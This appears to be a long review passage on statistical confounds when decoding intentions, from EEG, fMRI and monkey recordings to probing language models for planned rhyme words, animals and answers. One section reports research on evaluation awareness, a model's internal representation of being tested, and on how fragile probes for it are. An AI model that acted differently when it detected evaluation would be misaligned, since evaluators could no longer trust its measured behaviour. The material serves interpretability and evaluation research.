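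When Palazzo and colleagues showed the pictures in random order, accuracy for the true objects was also at chance, which is harder to reconcile with their defence. They had copied their critics' design, with an 11.5-minute session, so inattention may have weakened the signal. But the 50% figure still comes from test pictures shown in the same blocks as the training pictures, and filtering doesn't necessarily remove everything that identifies a block. In Li and colleagues' recordings, one network could still identify arbitrary block labels well above chance after filtering. Presenting the conditions in a mixed order, as Kunz and colleagues did for attempted and inner speech, avoids this dispute.

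### Prompt families

In probing research, the counterpart of a block is a family of similar prompts. Suppose a researcher writes 50 first lines for couplets and has a program reword each one 20 times, which gives 1,000 prompts. If they randomly assign 80% of the prompts to training, each test prompt will have about 15 close relatives in the training set. The model will probably end most of the couplets in a family with the same word. A probe can then score well by identifying the family and predicting its usual ending, just as the EEG decoder identified the block.

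To prevent this, the researcher has to keep each family entirely in either the training set or the test set, as Villuri and colleagues did with logical structures. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, took a similar precaution when they probed models for facts such as whether a character had acted intentionally. Their constructed stories covered eight types of scenario, and they tested each probe on a type left out of its training data. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English, because otherwise a translation of a test story could have appeared in the training data.

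Holding out template families requires each answer to appear in several families. If a plan always occurs with the same template, no split of the data can separate the two.

Families also reduce the number of independent observations, even in a properly separated test set. Suppose the 40 test couplets come from eight first lines with five versions each, and a probe with no information gets all five versions right or all five wrong. Its results amount to eight independent guesses instead of 40. The probability of at least 26 correct answers rises from 4.0% to 14.5%, because six correct families are enough. To keep that probability below 5%, the passing score would have to be seven families, or 35 correct answers.

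In practice, versions of a prompt are usually similar rather than identical, so the effective number lies somewhere in between. A standard approximation is

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between the probe's successes within a family. With 1,000 prompts in families of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of prompts is about 95. Writing more versions of the same 50 lines would barely increase it. The researcher should therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole families, not single prompts.

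### Neurons that drift in step

Slow changes can also produce a false result when trials with the same label aren't grouped into blocks. When an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, it learns how much reward to expect from each. Many researchers had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose firing tracked one of these expectations, or action-values. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that the usual test also finds such neurons where there can't be any.

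They simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random:

f(t + 1) = max[0, f(t) + z(t)]

Here f(t) is the firing rate on trial t, and z(t) is a small random step up or down. They then compared these neurons with action-values from a separately simulated animal. The test was passed by 42% of the neurons, although only about 10% should have passed by chance, because there were two action-values and each carried a 5% risk of a false positive.

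The test treats trials as independent, but a firing rate that was high on one trial is likely to be high on the next. Action-values also change gradually as the animal learns. Over a session of about 174 trials, each quantity may rise and fall only a few times, and two curves with so few turns often resemble each other by chance. Collecting more trials doesn't solve the problem. When the number of blocks was doubled, just as many neurons passed, because the test also accepted weaker correlations.

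Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired the same simulated action-values with recordings from unrelated experiments. The analysis falsely detected action-values in 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and in 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which were not making any choices.

The proposed solution compares each neuron's activity with action-values from many sessions. If a neuron really tracks an action-value, its activity should match the action-values from its own recording session better than those from sessions on other days. In earlier recordings from rats, the usual method had classified 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons, and the new test reduced that to 3.6%.

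The stricter test also misses real signals. Among simulated neurons that did represent action-values, it detected 29%, compared with 42% for the usual method. The low figure in rats therefore doesn't prove that such neurons are absent, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude only that the claim needs new experiments. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later paper that defends these signals, acknowledges that a genuine correlation is hard to demonstrate because neural activity and action-values both fluctuate slowly.

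Another of their findings applies even when the trials are independent. They simulated neurons that represented only the probability of choosing one action, in an animal that never calculated action-values. The usual method labelled 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons because they correlated significantly with one action-value and fell just short of significance with the other. A researcher could make the same mistake by concluding that a hidden state encodes a planned word but not the topic because only the word probe passed the 5% threshold. The right test is whether the two probes' scores differ from each other.

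### What a frozen model rules out

A frozen model has no direct counterpart to electrode drift, tiredness or learning during a session, so the order of the prompts can't create a false result unless later prompts in a shared conversation contain the earlier ones.

Within a single long text, however, neighbouring hidden states are as closely related as neighbouring trials. Suppose a researcher probes 500 positions in a story to predict how close the main character is to reaching a goal. The character tends to get closer as the story goes on, and the hidden states also reflect position in the text. The probe may therefore succeed just by detecting how far through the story each position is.

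Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's comparison between sessions would work here too. The researcher would pair the hidden states from one story with the progress curves from other stories of the same length. If the probe's predictions correlate at 0.60 with the correct curve and at 0.55 on average with the others, the predictions mostly reflect a trend that all the stories share.

Processing errors can still change the results. During Noël's study, a change in the invisible line-ending characters altered how the models divided the prompts into tokens, and that alone reversed the sign of a main result. Unlike drift, such an error affects every prompt the same way each time, so repeating the experiment won't expose it.

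### Answers from completely locked-in patients

People in a completely locked-in state have lost all voluntary movement, including eye movement. In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported that four such patients could answer questions by thinking "yes" or "no". The researchers decoded the answers from blood oxygen levels in the brain, which they measured with near-infrared light. On questions with known answers, the decoder was right about 70% of the time.

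Spüler (2019) reanalysed the published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*. A similar decoder, tuned only on training data, averaged 49.4% accuracy and was not significantly better than chance on any of 42 days.

Spüler also found an error in the test that had shown a difference between the brain's responses to "yes" and "no" questions. Chaudhary and colleagues had averaged each of 20 measurement channels over all trials and sessions, then treated the 20 averages as independent measurements. Suppose that, by luck, the average response was 0.30 units higher for one set of questions, and every channel recorded a difference between 0.28 and 0.32. With 20 measurements in such close agreement, the difference would be statistically significant. But all the channels recorded the same trials, so their agreement shows only that they were measuring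 much the same thing.

To check this, Spüler shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels and repeated the test ten times, finding a significant difference every time. When he averaged over channels first, so that the test compared sessions instead, the difference disappeared in all four patients.

Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer (2019) replied to Spüler that averaging over channels reduces 20 separate signals to one and is therefore not comparable with their method. They also presented a general linear model analysis as evidence that the responses differed. Their objection has some force because, as Spüler acknowledges, averaging can hide a signal that appears in only a few channels. But his other analysis treated each channel separately and still found no difference. The objection also doesn't explain why the original test gave significant results for shuffled labels.

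The disagreement over the decoder's accuracy is harder to settle. Scherer thinks the two sides probably used different values for one of the decoder's settings, but the original report didn't give enough detail to check. Scherer also recommends testing the decoder on data recorded after its training data, which is closer to how a patient would use the device.

The journal withdrew the 2017 paper in December 2019 because of scientific misconduct, not the statistical error. According to the editors' *Retraction* (2019), investigations by the University of Tübingen and the German Research Foundation had found misconduct in how the authors collected, handled and analysed data. The investigators did not comment on the underlying method. Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* lists selective use of data, missing data and undisclosed analysis scripts among the university's concerns. The authors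 stood by their work and said they would challenge the findings in court. A separate *Retraction* withdrew their reply to Spüler.

Later evidence suggests that communication from this state is possible by another method. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (2022) describes a man with ALS and electrodes implanted in his motor cortex. He learned to raise and lower the firing rate of neurons by listening to feedback, and used this to select letters and spell words and phrases. The result comes from one patient and a different kind of recording, so it doesn't support the 2017 data.

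Researchers can repeat the averaging error in many ways when they test a language model. They might average a probe's output over all prompts at each of 62 layers, then treat the layers as 62 independent confirmations. Treating tokens from one text, or several probes trained on the same prompts, as independent would create the same false certainty. Researchers can easily copy Spüler's check by shuffling the labels between prompt families and repeating the whole analysis many times. About 5% of the repeats should be significant. If most of them are, the analysis is wrong, whatever result the real labels give.

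### One wording, one result

A probe's result can be statistically sound for one set of prompts and still not hold for another. Noël's study, published in August 2026, examined this problem for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of being tested. The study did not look for plans, but the same method could be used to find them. Researchers record hidden states for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. They measure how well the resulting direction separates new prompts of the two kinds. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues had found that this score rose with model size, while Archit Manek had found that it fell.

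Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to describe ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs. The task text inside them was byte-identical. For each pair, he computed a direction in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He scored each direction on the same 400 prompts and calculated the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 pairs positive and 15 negative. Both published findings could therefore come from the same models. One announcement described a trial that human supervisors were watching. When Noël contrasted it with an agent halfway through a live job, the correlation was +0.94. When he contrasted it with a private everyday chat, the correlation was −0.82.

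Correlations over only four models could easily be noise. To test this, Noël split the 400 prompts in half and measured how steeply the score rose or fell with model size in each half. The slopes for the 36 pairs correlated at 0.78 between the halves, so the trend depended mostly on the wording, not on which prompts were used for scoring. Two other model families, with six and four sizes, also gave both positive and negative correlations.

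The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. For different pairs of wordings, the average similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël then divided the variation in scores among its sources. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8%. Much more came from the interaction between model and wording, which means that different wordings ranked the models in different orders. The reliability of a comparison between models is

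reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn)

Here k is the number of wordings and n is the number of batches of test prompts. σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw is the variance from models reacting differently to wordings, σ²ₘᵢ is the variance from models reacting differently to test prompts, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean the scores reflect only differences between models. With one wording, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because a larger n does not reduce σ²ₘw/k. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

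Noël recommends about nine wordings if models differ as much as published results suggest. The estimate rests on four models, and reliability varied widely in the other two families, so nine is a rough guide. A researcher claiming that one model plans more than another would face the same problem. The two models might rank differently under "Write a rhyming couplet" than under "Finish this poem so that it rhymes", and the researcher wouldn't discover this by testing a thousand first lines under one instruction.

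Another weakness was that most of the prompts labelled as tests were multiple-choice questions, while the non-test prompts were requests from real users. A classifier based only on which words each prompt contained, with no access to a model, separated the two kinds with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing. A direction that detected multiple-choice questions would therefore have seemed to detect evaluation awareness.

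### Random labels and untrained networks

A probe with millions of weights may learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. As Noël summarises the method, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and report the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

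In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising which one belongs to each word. For couplets, a researcher could assign a random answer to each word that ends a first line, so that "fright" always goes with "table". Suppose a probe predicts the real endings with 60% accuracy and the random ones with 55%, on new first lines that end in words from its training data. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only five percentage points, so it could have got most of its score by memorising the usual answer for each word.

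High selectivity rules out much of this memorising, but it doesn't rule out a confound. "Fright" rhymes with "night" but not with "table", so a probe that detects the sound of "fright" will do well on real endings and badly on random ones, even if the model has planned nothing.

Noël had to adapt the method, because a direction made by subtracting averages has no training labels to memorise. For each pair of prompts, he subtracted one hidden state from the other, flipped the sign of the difference at random, and averaged the results. The resulting direction was unrelated to evaluation, but it still scored between 70% and 116% of the values Manek had published. Part of the reason is that the published score was the best over all layers, so even a meaningless direction could score well at some layer by chance. But layer selection doesn't explain everything. When Noël corrected for it in Maheep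 Chaudhary and colleagues' results, their correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561.

A researcher can also run the same prompts through an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, and train a new probe on its hidden states to predict the endings that the trained model wrote. The untrained network can't have planned those endings, but its hidden states still contain a mixture of the tokens in the prompt. Because each state has thousands of numbers, a linear probe can often recover which words were there. If probing predicts 40% of the endings from the untrained network and 60% from the trained one, most of the success on the trained network doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

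Nothing makes an untrained network represent "fright" and "night" as similar, so this baseline will do badly when the test set contains rhyme words that weren't in the probe's training data. A gap between the trained and untrained networks may then show only that training taught the model how words sound. The model needs this knowledge to rhyme, but it can have it without planning a particular ending.

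| Comparison | What a high score suggests | What a low score can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A new random label for every prompt | Test data influenced the training or the choice of layer | A cue that goes with the real labels |
| One random label per prompt family, with each family in both training and test sets | The probe can recognise families | A cue that many families share |
| One random label per rhyme word | The probe can memorise a list of words and answers | A simple relation between word and answer, such as sound |
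| An untrained network with the real labels | Scrambled prompt words are enough | Learned information about the prompt that the model doesn't use to choose the ending |

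## When does activity that predicts a choice count as a decision?

Suppose someone usually drinks coffee after a bad night and tea after a good one. A decoder that detected tiredness in their brain activity could predict the drink before they had thought about breakfast, and the prediction could hold up on new data with sound statistics. But the decoder would have detected only a leaning toward coffee, and the person might still choose tea.

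Neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about whether the brain activity that comes before a free choice is a decision or only a leaning. A person who is only leaning toward a choice has not committed to it and may still do something else.

### The readiness potential

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that a slow negative voltage builds up over the brain's motor areas before people move of their own accord. This voltage, called the readiness potential, appears in EEG averaged over many movements and can begin a second or more before movement starts.

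Benjamin Libet used the readiness potential to study when people decide to move. His participants watched a fast-moving clock dial, moved whenever they felt like it, and then reported where the dial had been when they first felt the urge to move. The readiness potential began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of deciding.

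*The performance of mind* objects that before the readiness potential began, Libet's participants had already consciously agreed to move, so only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Libet's conclusion also assumes that the brain makes the decision at the moment the voltage starts to rise, and a later model cast doubt on that assumption.

### How noise can look like preparation

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that random fluctuations produce most of the rise. In their model, a level of activity x changes at each small step of time:

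change in x = push + noise − leak × x

The push is a constant input that comes from the task, since participants know they have to move at some point. The noise is a new random number at every step, and the leak pulls x back towards zero. The movement begins shortly after x crosses a threshold.

Suppose the push is 1 and the leak is 0.1. Without noise, x would climb to 10 and stay there, because the leak would then cancel the push. If the threshold is 12, noise has to raise x the last 2 units. At each step x keeps 90% of its distance from 10, so a chance rise takes many steps to fade.

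Suppose a researcher lines up many recordings at the moment x reaches 12 and averages the values of x at each earlier step. One step before the crossing, the average is about 11.8. Ten steps before, it is about 10.7, and thirty steps before, about 10.1. (These figures ignore the fact that x can't have crossed the threshold earlier.) The average rises smoothly, which looks like preparation, although nothing at the start of the rise made the crossing inevitable. At other times x may have risen just as far and fallen back, but those rises are missing from the average because no movement followed them.

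Schurger and colleagues tested the model against data from 16 people who did Libet's task. They chose the model's settings to match how long the participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the average readiness potential from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the movement (r² = 0.96).

The researchers then added a click at unpredictable times, and participants had to press the button as soon as they heard it. If activity is always drifting, people should react fastest when it is near the threshold. The voltage in the half-second before the click was indeed more negative for the fastest third of reactions than for the slowest third. Participants couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come. If they had been about to move anyway, they said "coincidence", and the researchers excluded those trials.

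In this model, the decision comes when x crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Participants reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the press on average, so the model removes the long gap between decision and awareness. But Schurger and colleagues say their study shows only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does.

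Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has measured these fluctuations directly. They also describe a rival model in which a starting level and a speed are drawn at random at the beginning of each trial, and activity then rises in a straight line. This model also fits the readiness potential, gives realistic waiting times and predicts faster reactions to a click when the voltage is more negative. But the time of the movement is fixed from the start of the trial.

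Other evidence also suggests that noise alone does not explain the rise. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared actions whose timing people chose with actions they made on instruction. EEG became more consistent from trial to trial before both, but more so before the self-timed actions. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the extra assumption that noise decreases before a self-timed action.

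The rival model doesn't support Libet's conclusion either. Someone who knew the starting level and speed could predict exactly when the person would move without interruption, but a click could still make them move sooner. An outcome can therefore be predictable from the start, before the person has committed to it.

### Left or right, seconds ahead

Libet's participants chose only when to move. The best-known attempt to predict which of two movements a person would choose is *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), which Haynes, one of Bogler's co-authors, also worked on. Participants watched a stream of letters while being scanned and pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On average, they pressed 21.6 seconds into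 the trial, and their reports placed 88.6% of the decisions within the last second before the press.

A decoder could predict which of two buttons a person would press from activity in frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, 7 seconds before the person reported deciding. Its accuracy was about 60%, where chance was 50%. The scans measured blood oxygen, which lags behind neural activity, so the researchers estimated that the predictive activity occurred up to 10 seconds before the reported decision.

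If the decoder is equally accurate for both buttons, the information it provides is

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

Accuracy of 60% doesn't show whether the brain had decided, because a firm decision measured badly and a slight leaning measured well could both produce it. Even after the press, accuracy in motor cortex reached only about 75%, so the scanner clearly missed a lot of information about the choice.

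Jeay Bizot (2023) used EEG to compare choices that people had planned in advance with choices they left to the last moment. Preparatory activity began a second or more before the last-moment choices, but a decoder could not predict what people would choose until very close to the movement. This suggests that the early activity was preparation to act, before people had settled on a choice. But EEG might have missed the fine patterns that Soon and colleagues found with a scanner.

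### Predicting a choice from the one before

People are bad at behaving randomly. When asked to produce a random series of two responses, they typically switch about 60% of the time. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, give the example of someone who chooses between adding (A) and subtracting (S) ten times:

S A A A S A S A S S

The series has five of each choice, but someone who always predicted a switch would be right for six of the last nine. With a coin toss for the first choice, the expected accuracy over all ten is 65%.

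Soon and colleagues tried to prevent bias by analysing equal numbers of left and right presses, but this doesn't balance the presses that came just before them. If activity from the previous press lingers in the brain, a decoder can use it to predict the next press when the person has a habit of switching or repeating.

Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, repeated the button task with 20 people and no scanner. They trained a classifier to predict each press from the previous one alone. Soon and colleagues had excluded 24 of their 36 participants for pressing one button much more often than the other. When Lages and Jaworska applied the same rule, 12 people remained and the classifier was 61.6% accurate. When they included everyone except one person whose presses were too unbalanced to analyse, accuracy was 55.4%, which was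 not significantly above chance. In a similar task where people chose to add or subtract, the previous choice predicted the next one 64.1% of the time.

A classifier that used no brain data had therefore matched the accuracy of predictions from brain scans. But two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons, and Lages and Jaworska acknowledge that their results are not enough to dismiss the original findings.

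*Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) accepts that the choices were not fully random. In its data, the previous choice predicted the next one about 62% to 64% of the time. But the paper argues that activity lingering from the previous choice could explain the result only if that choice could be decoded from the scans extremely well.

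A short calculation supports this. Let q be the decoder's accuracy for the previous choice, and suppose that the previous choice predicts the next one 63% of the time. If the decoder's errors are independent of the person's habits, its accuracy for the next choice is

0.63q + 0.37(1 − q)

For this to reach 60%, q must be about 88%. Soon and colleagues checked by training the same decoder to identify the previous choice, and found no decodable information about it. *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* reports that scans predicted, up to 11 seconds ahead, what people would choose to imagine. It used the same check and also ruled out lingering activity.

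This is a good answer to the objection that the decoder was reading the last button press, but it doesn't show that the brain had already decided, because a current leaning toward one button would give the same result. A person might feel that it was time to press left again, and brain activity could reflect that feeling without representing any single earlier press. Lages and colleagues recommend a stricter comparison, in which decoding must predict choices better than response bias and the pattern of switching do, or must work separately after each kind of previous choice.

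### Moments when no movement follows

If researchers want to know whether a signal marks a commitment, they also need to look at the times when nobody moved. Suppose that a recording contains 10,000 one-second windows and that a movement follows 100 of them. A certain rise in activity appears before 90 of the 100 movements, but also in 10% of the other 9,900 windows. Then

probability of a movement after a rise = 90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

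Someone who predicted a movement from every rise would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A researcher who examined only the movements would miss these false alarms, find the rise before 90% of the movements, and perhaps call it a decision. Schurger and colleagues suggest that such false alarms explain why the readiness potential has not worked especially well as a trigger for brain-computer interfaces.

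*Suppress Me if You Can* describes an experiment in which participants tried to move with as small a readiness potential as possible. After each movement, they saw how large the potential had been. There was no evidence that they could suppress it and still move. A rising potential may therefore be a regular part of spontaneous movement, but the experiment doesn't show how often the potential rises without a movement following.

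### Changes of mind

With enough electrodes, researchers can follow a single choice as it develops. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (2015), Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues showed two monkeys a pair of targets behind virtual barriers. Sometimes a barrier blocked one target, which forced the choice, and sometimes the monkey could reach either. The monkey then had to keep its hand and eyes still for up to a second.

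The researchers trained a decoder only on the forced choices and then applied it to the free ones. In the larger data sets, it identified 96% of one monkey's free choices and 88% of the other's 200 milliseconds before the reach. In two smaller data sets, it identified 80%. Because its training included no free choices, the decoder couldn't have learned the monkeys' habits in making them.

On most free choices, the decoded plan formed quickly and stayed the same. On some, it pointed first to one target and then to the other, and on others it formed slowly. A brief switch could be noise, so the researchers checked the decoder on trials where a barrier moved partway through the wait and blocked one of the two targets at random. The monkey should already have chosen the blocked target on about half of these trials and would then have to change its plan. The decoded plan did switch on about half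 of them.

They also looked at trials where the barrier moved around the time of the go signal. If the decoder indicated that a monkey had been planning to reach for the newly blocked target, the monkey should have needed extra time. One monkey was 68 milliseconds slower on these trials. The other was 24 milliseconds slower, which was not statistically significant.

The early activity was therefore a plan by most standards. It specified a target, it was the same kind of activity that preceded forced reaches, and in at least one monkey, abandoning it took time. But the monkey could still abandon it, so preparatory activity can be specific to a coming movement without committing the animal to make it.

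### The last moment to cancel

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people were committed to a movement by trying to interrupt it. In their game, described in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, people earned points by pressing a button with their foot before a red light came on. At first the light came on at random. The researchers used EEG from this stage to train a computer to detect each person's readiness potential. The computer then turned on the light when it predicted a press.

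People could cancel the movement even after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. The start of the potential therefore did not mark a commitment to press. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which summarises this work, calls the limit the point of no return and says it probably varies from trial to trial. *Probing for Intentions* cites another experiment that put it at about 130 milliseconds.

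These figures are close to the 150 milliseconds in Schurger's model, but they measure something slightly different. A person needs time to see the light and act on it, so the light may come too late even if the brain isn't yet committed. The brain could therefore commit later than the point of no return suggests. In either case, most of the readiness potential comes before the commitment.

### Animals in an unfinished story

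In 2025, Zhichen Dong and colleagues asked language models to write stories and trained probes to predict attributes of the stories from the hidden states of the prompt. They treated the probes' success as evidence that the models had planned their responses. Hanna and Ameisen retested this claim in the animal experiment.

They took 1,000 opening sentences from children's stories and kept the cases where the model went on to introduce one of its four most common animals. On Llama-3 8B, which Dong's team had also used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. Picking one of the four animals at random would score at most about 0.25, so the probe worked, much as it had for Dong's team.

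But patching in another prompt's hidden states changed the animal in under 30% of cases, and produced that prompt's animal in under 10%. Some of those matches may have been chance, because a disturbance that made the model pick one of the other three common animals at random would produce the intended one a third of the time.

The sentences also contained little sign of a plan. In one, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but many other animals can be small and curious, so the model may not have chosen the fox until it reached that word. Before then, its hidden states might have reflected only which animals suited the story. Such states could still help predict the fox, just as tiredness can help predict that someone will order coffee before they decide to.

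Two of the details are compatible with a plan. The swap worked better in Llama-3 8B than in the Qwen models, so the negative result is weakest for the one model that both teams tested. The swap also changed only the last position, and the model might have stored the choice at several.

### A rise that comes from choosing the endings

Averaging backwards can mislead researchers in language models too. Suppose that a model samples its words at random and ends a certain couplet with "night" in 60 of 100 runs. Halfway through the second line, the words in 50 runs make "night" 90% likely, and the words in the other 50 make it 30% likely. The average is still 60%, because of a general rule:

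average over all runs of P(night | text so far) = P(night | prompt)

Now suppose that a researcher analyses only the 60 runs that ended in "night". Of these, 45 came from the first group and 15 from the second, so the average halfway through is

(45 × 90% + 15 × 30%) / 60 = 75%

The average probability rises from 60% at the line break to 75% halfway through and 100% at the end. A probe that tracked these probabilities perfectly would produce the same curve. It would look as if the model were gradually deciding, even if the early words had been picked by chance and the model had only continued from them. If the researcher includes the 40 runs that ended differently, the average stays at 60% throughout.

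The individual runs are more useful. If the probability of "night" jumps at one word, the researcher can sample many new continuations from just before that word and see how often the ending changes. This corresponds to finding rises in brain activity that led to no movement.

### When the next word contradicts the plan

Hanna and Ameisen also ran a test that resembles moving a barrier during the wait. They gave models sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", which should continue with "is 1". They then forced the models to use the wrong verb and checked whether they still wrote the right number.

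When forced to continue from the wrong verb, the smaller Qwen models nearly always still wrote the right number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did this much less often. They tended to change the number to match the verb, writing "1" after "is" even when the right number was higher.

The small models kept to their number, but that is not in itself evidence that they settled on it early. They were poor at choosing "is" when it was needed, which suggests that the number had little influence on the verb. They may have worked out the number only when it was due and ignored the verb. The 14-billion-parameter model did use the coming number to choose the verb, yet it was one of the two models that gave the number up most readily, so a plan can affect earlier words and still be open to revision.

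The results for "a" and "an" were similar but less clear. Models usually wrote the expected noun after the correct article, but even the best models did so only 30% to 40% of the time after the wrong one.

### Answers predicted before the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning begins, the reasoning may justify a decision the model has already made. Or the probe may have detected only a first guess that the reasoning could change.

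The first guess is easy to measure, because a researcher can ask the model to answer at once without reasoning. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions with two options, this immediate answer matches the final one 780 times. A probe on the hidden state before the reasoning predicts the final answer 800 times, which looks slightly better. The results might break down like this:

| | Questions | Probe predicts the final answer |
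|---|---|---|
| Reasoning kept the first guess | 780 | 750 |
| Reasoning overturned the first guess | 220 | 50 |

On the 220 questions where the model changed its answer, the probe predicted the final answer only 50 times and the first guess the other 170 times. Its overall accuracy of 80% would therefore come mostly from detecting an initial leaning that the reasoning usually didn't change. To support a claim of early commitment, the probe would also have to predict the final answer well on these 220 questions, which would suggest that the model's activity already indicated the coming change.

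Another measure is how often the model reaches the same answer when it reasons many times from the same prompt. If 65 of 100 runs end in the same answer, the model was at most leaning toward it before it began. Even if 97 do, the model may not have committed to the answer beforehand, because the question might be so easy that almost any sensible reasoning leads there. Most people who multiply 7 by 8 will get 56 without having decided on it in advance.

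A more direct test, also a proposal, would copy the moving barrier. Halfway through the model's reasoning, the researcher inserts a correction that changes the right answer, such as a note that one number in the question was a misprint. If the model switches to the new answer, it was not committed to the old one, however well the probe had predicted it. If the model keeps the old answer, the researcher has to check that it can use the correction, by putting the same note in the original question. If the model then gets the new answer right, something it did before the halfway point made the old answer harder to change. The researcher can then move the note earlier and later to find out when that happens, and whether it happens before the model has written any reasoning.

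## Does changing the supposed plan change what follows?

Inserting a correction into a model's reasoning changes the text the model reads. To test whether a particular pattern of internal activity is the plan, a researcher has to keep the input the same, change the pattern itself, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Neuroscientists did this in animals waiting to respond long before anyone tried it on a language model.

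### Disturbing a movement during the wait

In 2007, Mark Churchland and Krishna Shenoy passed electric current through the premotor cortex of monkeys that were waiting to reach. The monkeys still reached, but they started later. Monkeys normally react faster after a wait because they have had time to prepare, and Lara and colleagues note that disrupting the activity removed this advantage. The need to prepare again would explain the delay if the current pushed the neural population out of its prepared state. This explanation fits the link between that state and reaction time described in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*.

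Stimulation can also make a movement start sooner. In *Effect of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (TMS) on Parietal and Premotor Cortex*, researchers applied magnetic pulses through the skull while people were planning to reach. A pulse over the premotor cortex at three quarters of the average reaction time made the reach start earlier. The researchers suggest that the pulse activated the area before it would have become active by itself.

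A change in reaction time doesn't reveal which movement the brain had prepared, so an intervention that makes an animal choose the wrong one is more informative. Morandell and Huber (2017), in *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, trained mice to push or pull a small joystick with one forepaw. A slow or fast vibration told the mouse which to do. The vibration lasted a second, the mouse waited another second, and a tone then gave it a second to respond. The mice had a genetic change that made inhibitory neurons in their cortex respond to blue light, so the researchers could silence a patch of cortex by shining a laser through the skull. On about a third of trials, they silenced areas that control the forelimb. When they silenced two such areas together, they got these results:

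| When the laser was on | Quality of choice (0 is guessing) | Trials with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.1 | 84% |
| During the vibration | 0.5 | No significant change |
| During the wait | 0.9 | 86% |
| During the response | 1.4 | 39% |

When the laser was on during the wait, the mice responded as often as usual but chose the wrong direction more often. When it was on during the response, they often failed to move, but when they did move, their choices were not significantly worse. The same cortex therefore contributed to the choice before the tone and to the movement after it. The vibration had stopped before the wait began, so the laser can't have kept the mice from feeling it. But the laser may have disturbed their memory of the vibration instead of their plan.

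Silencing only one of the two areas during the wait had no significant effect on choice. Morandell and Huber suggest that each area may be able to compensate for the other. However, the difference between silencing one area and silencing both was not significant either, so this experiment is weak evidence for this explanation.

Nuo Li and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2016 by silencing a motor planning area on one side of the mouse brain. The plan recovered with help from the matching area on the other side. Someone who saw only that the mouse still chose correctly might have concluded that the silenced area held no plan. A change in behavior can also mislead, because silencing one area may deprive others of their usual input. Morandell and Huber point out that researchers can detect this only by recording from those other areas at the same time.

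### Replacing the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues carried out the best-known intervention on a language model's plan, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the couplet about the carrot, features for the sound of "it" activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

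The researchers also tested words that the model had no reason to choose. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at the line break while suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit". This made "green" a likely ending, but the same change at any other position had no effect. In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding the feature for "green" or "rabbit" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, the model normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

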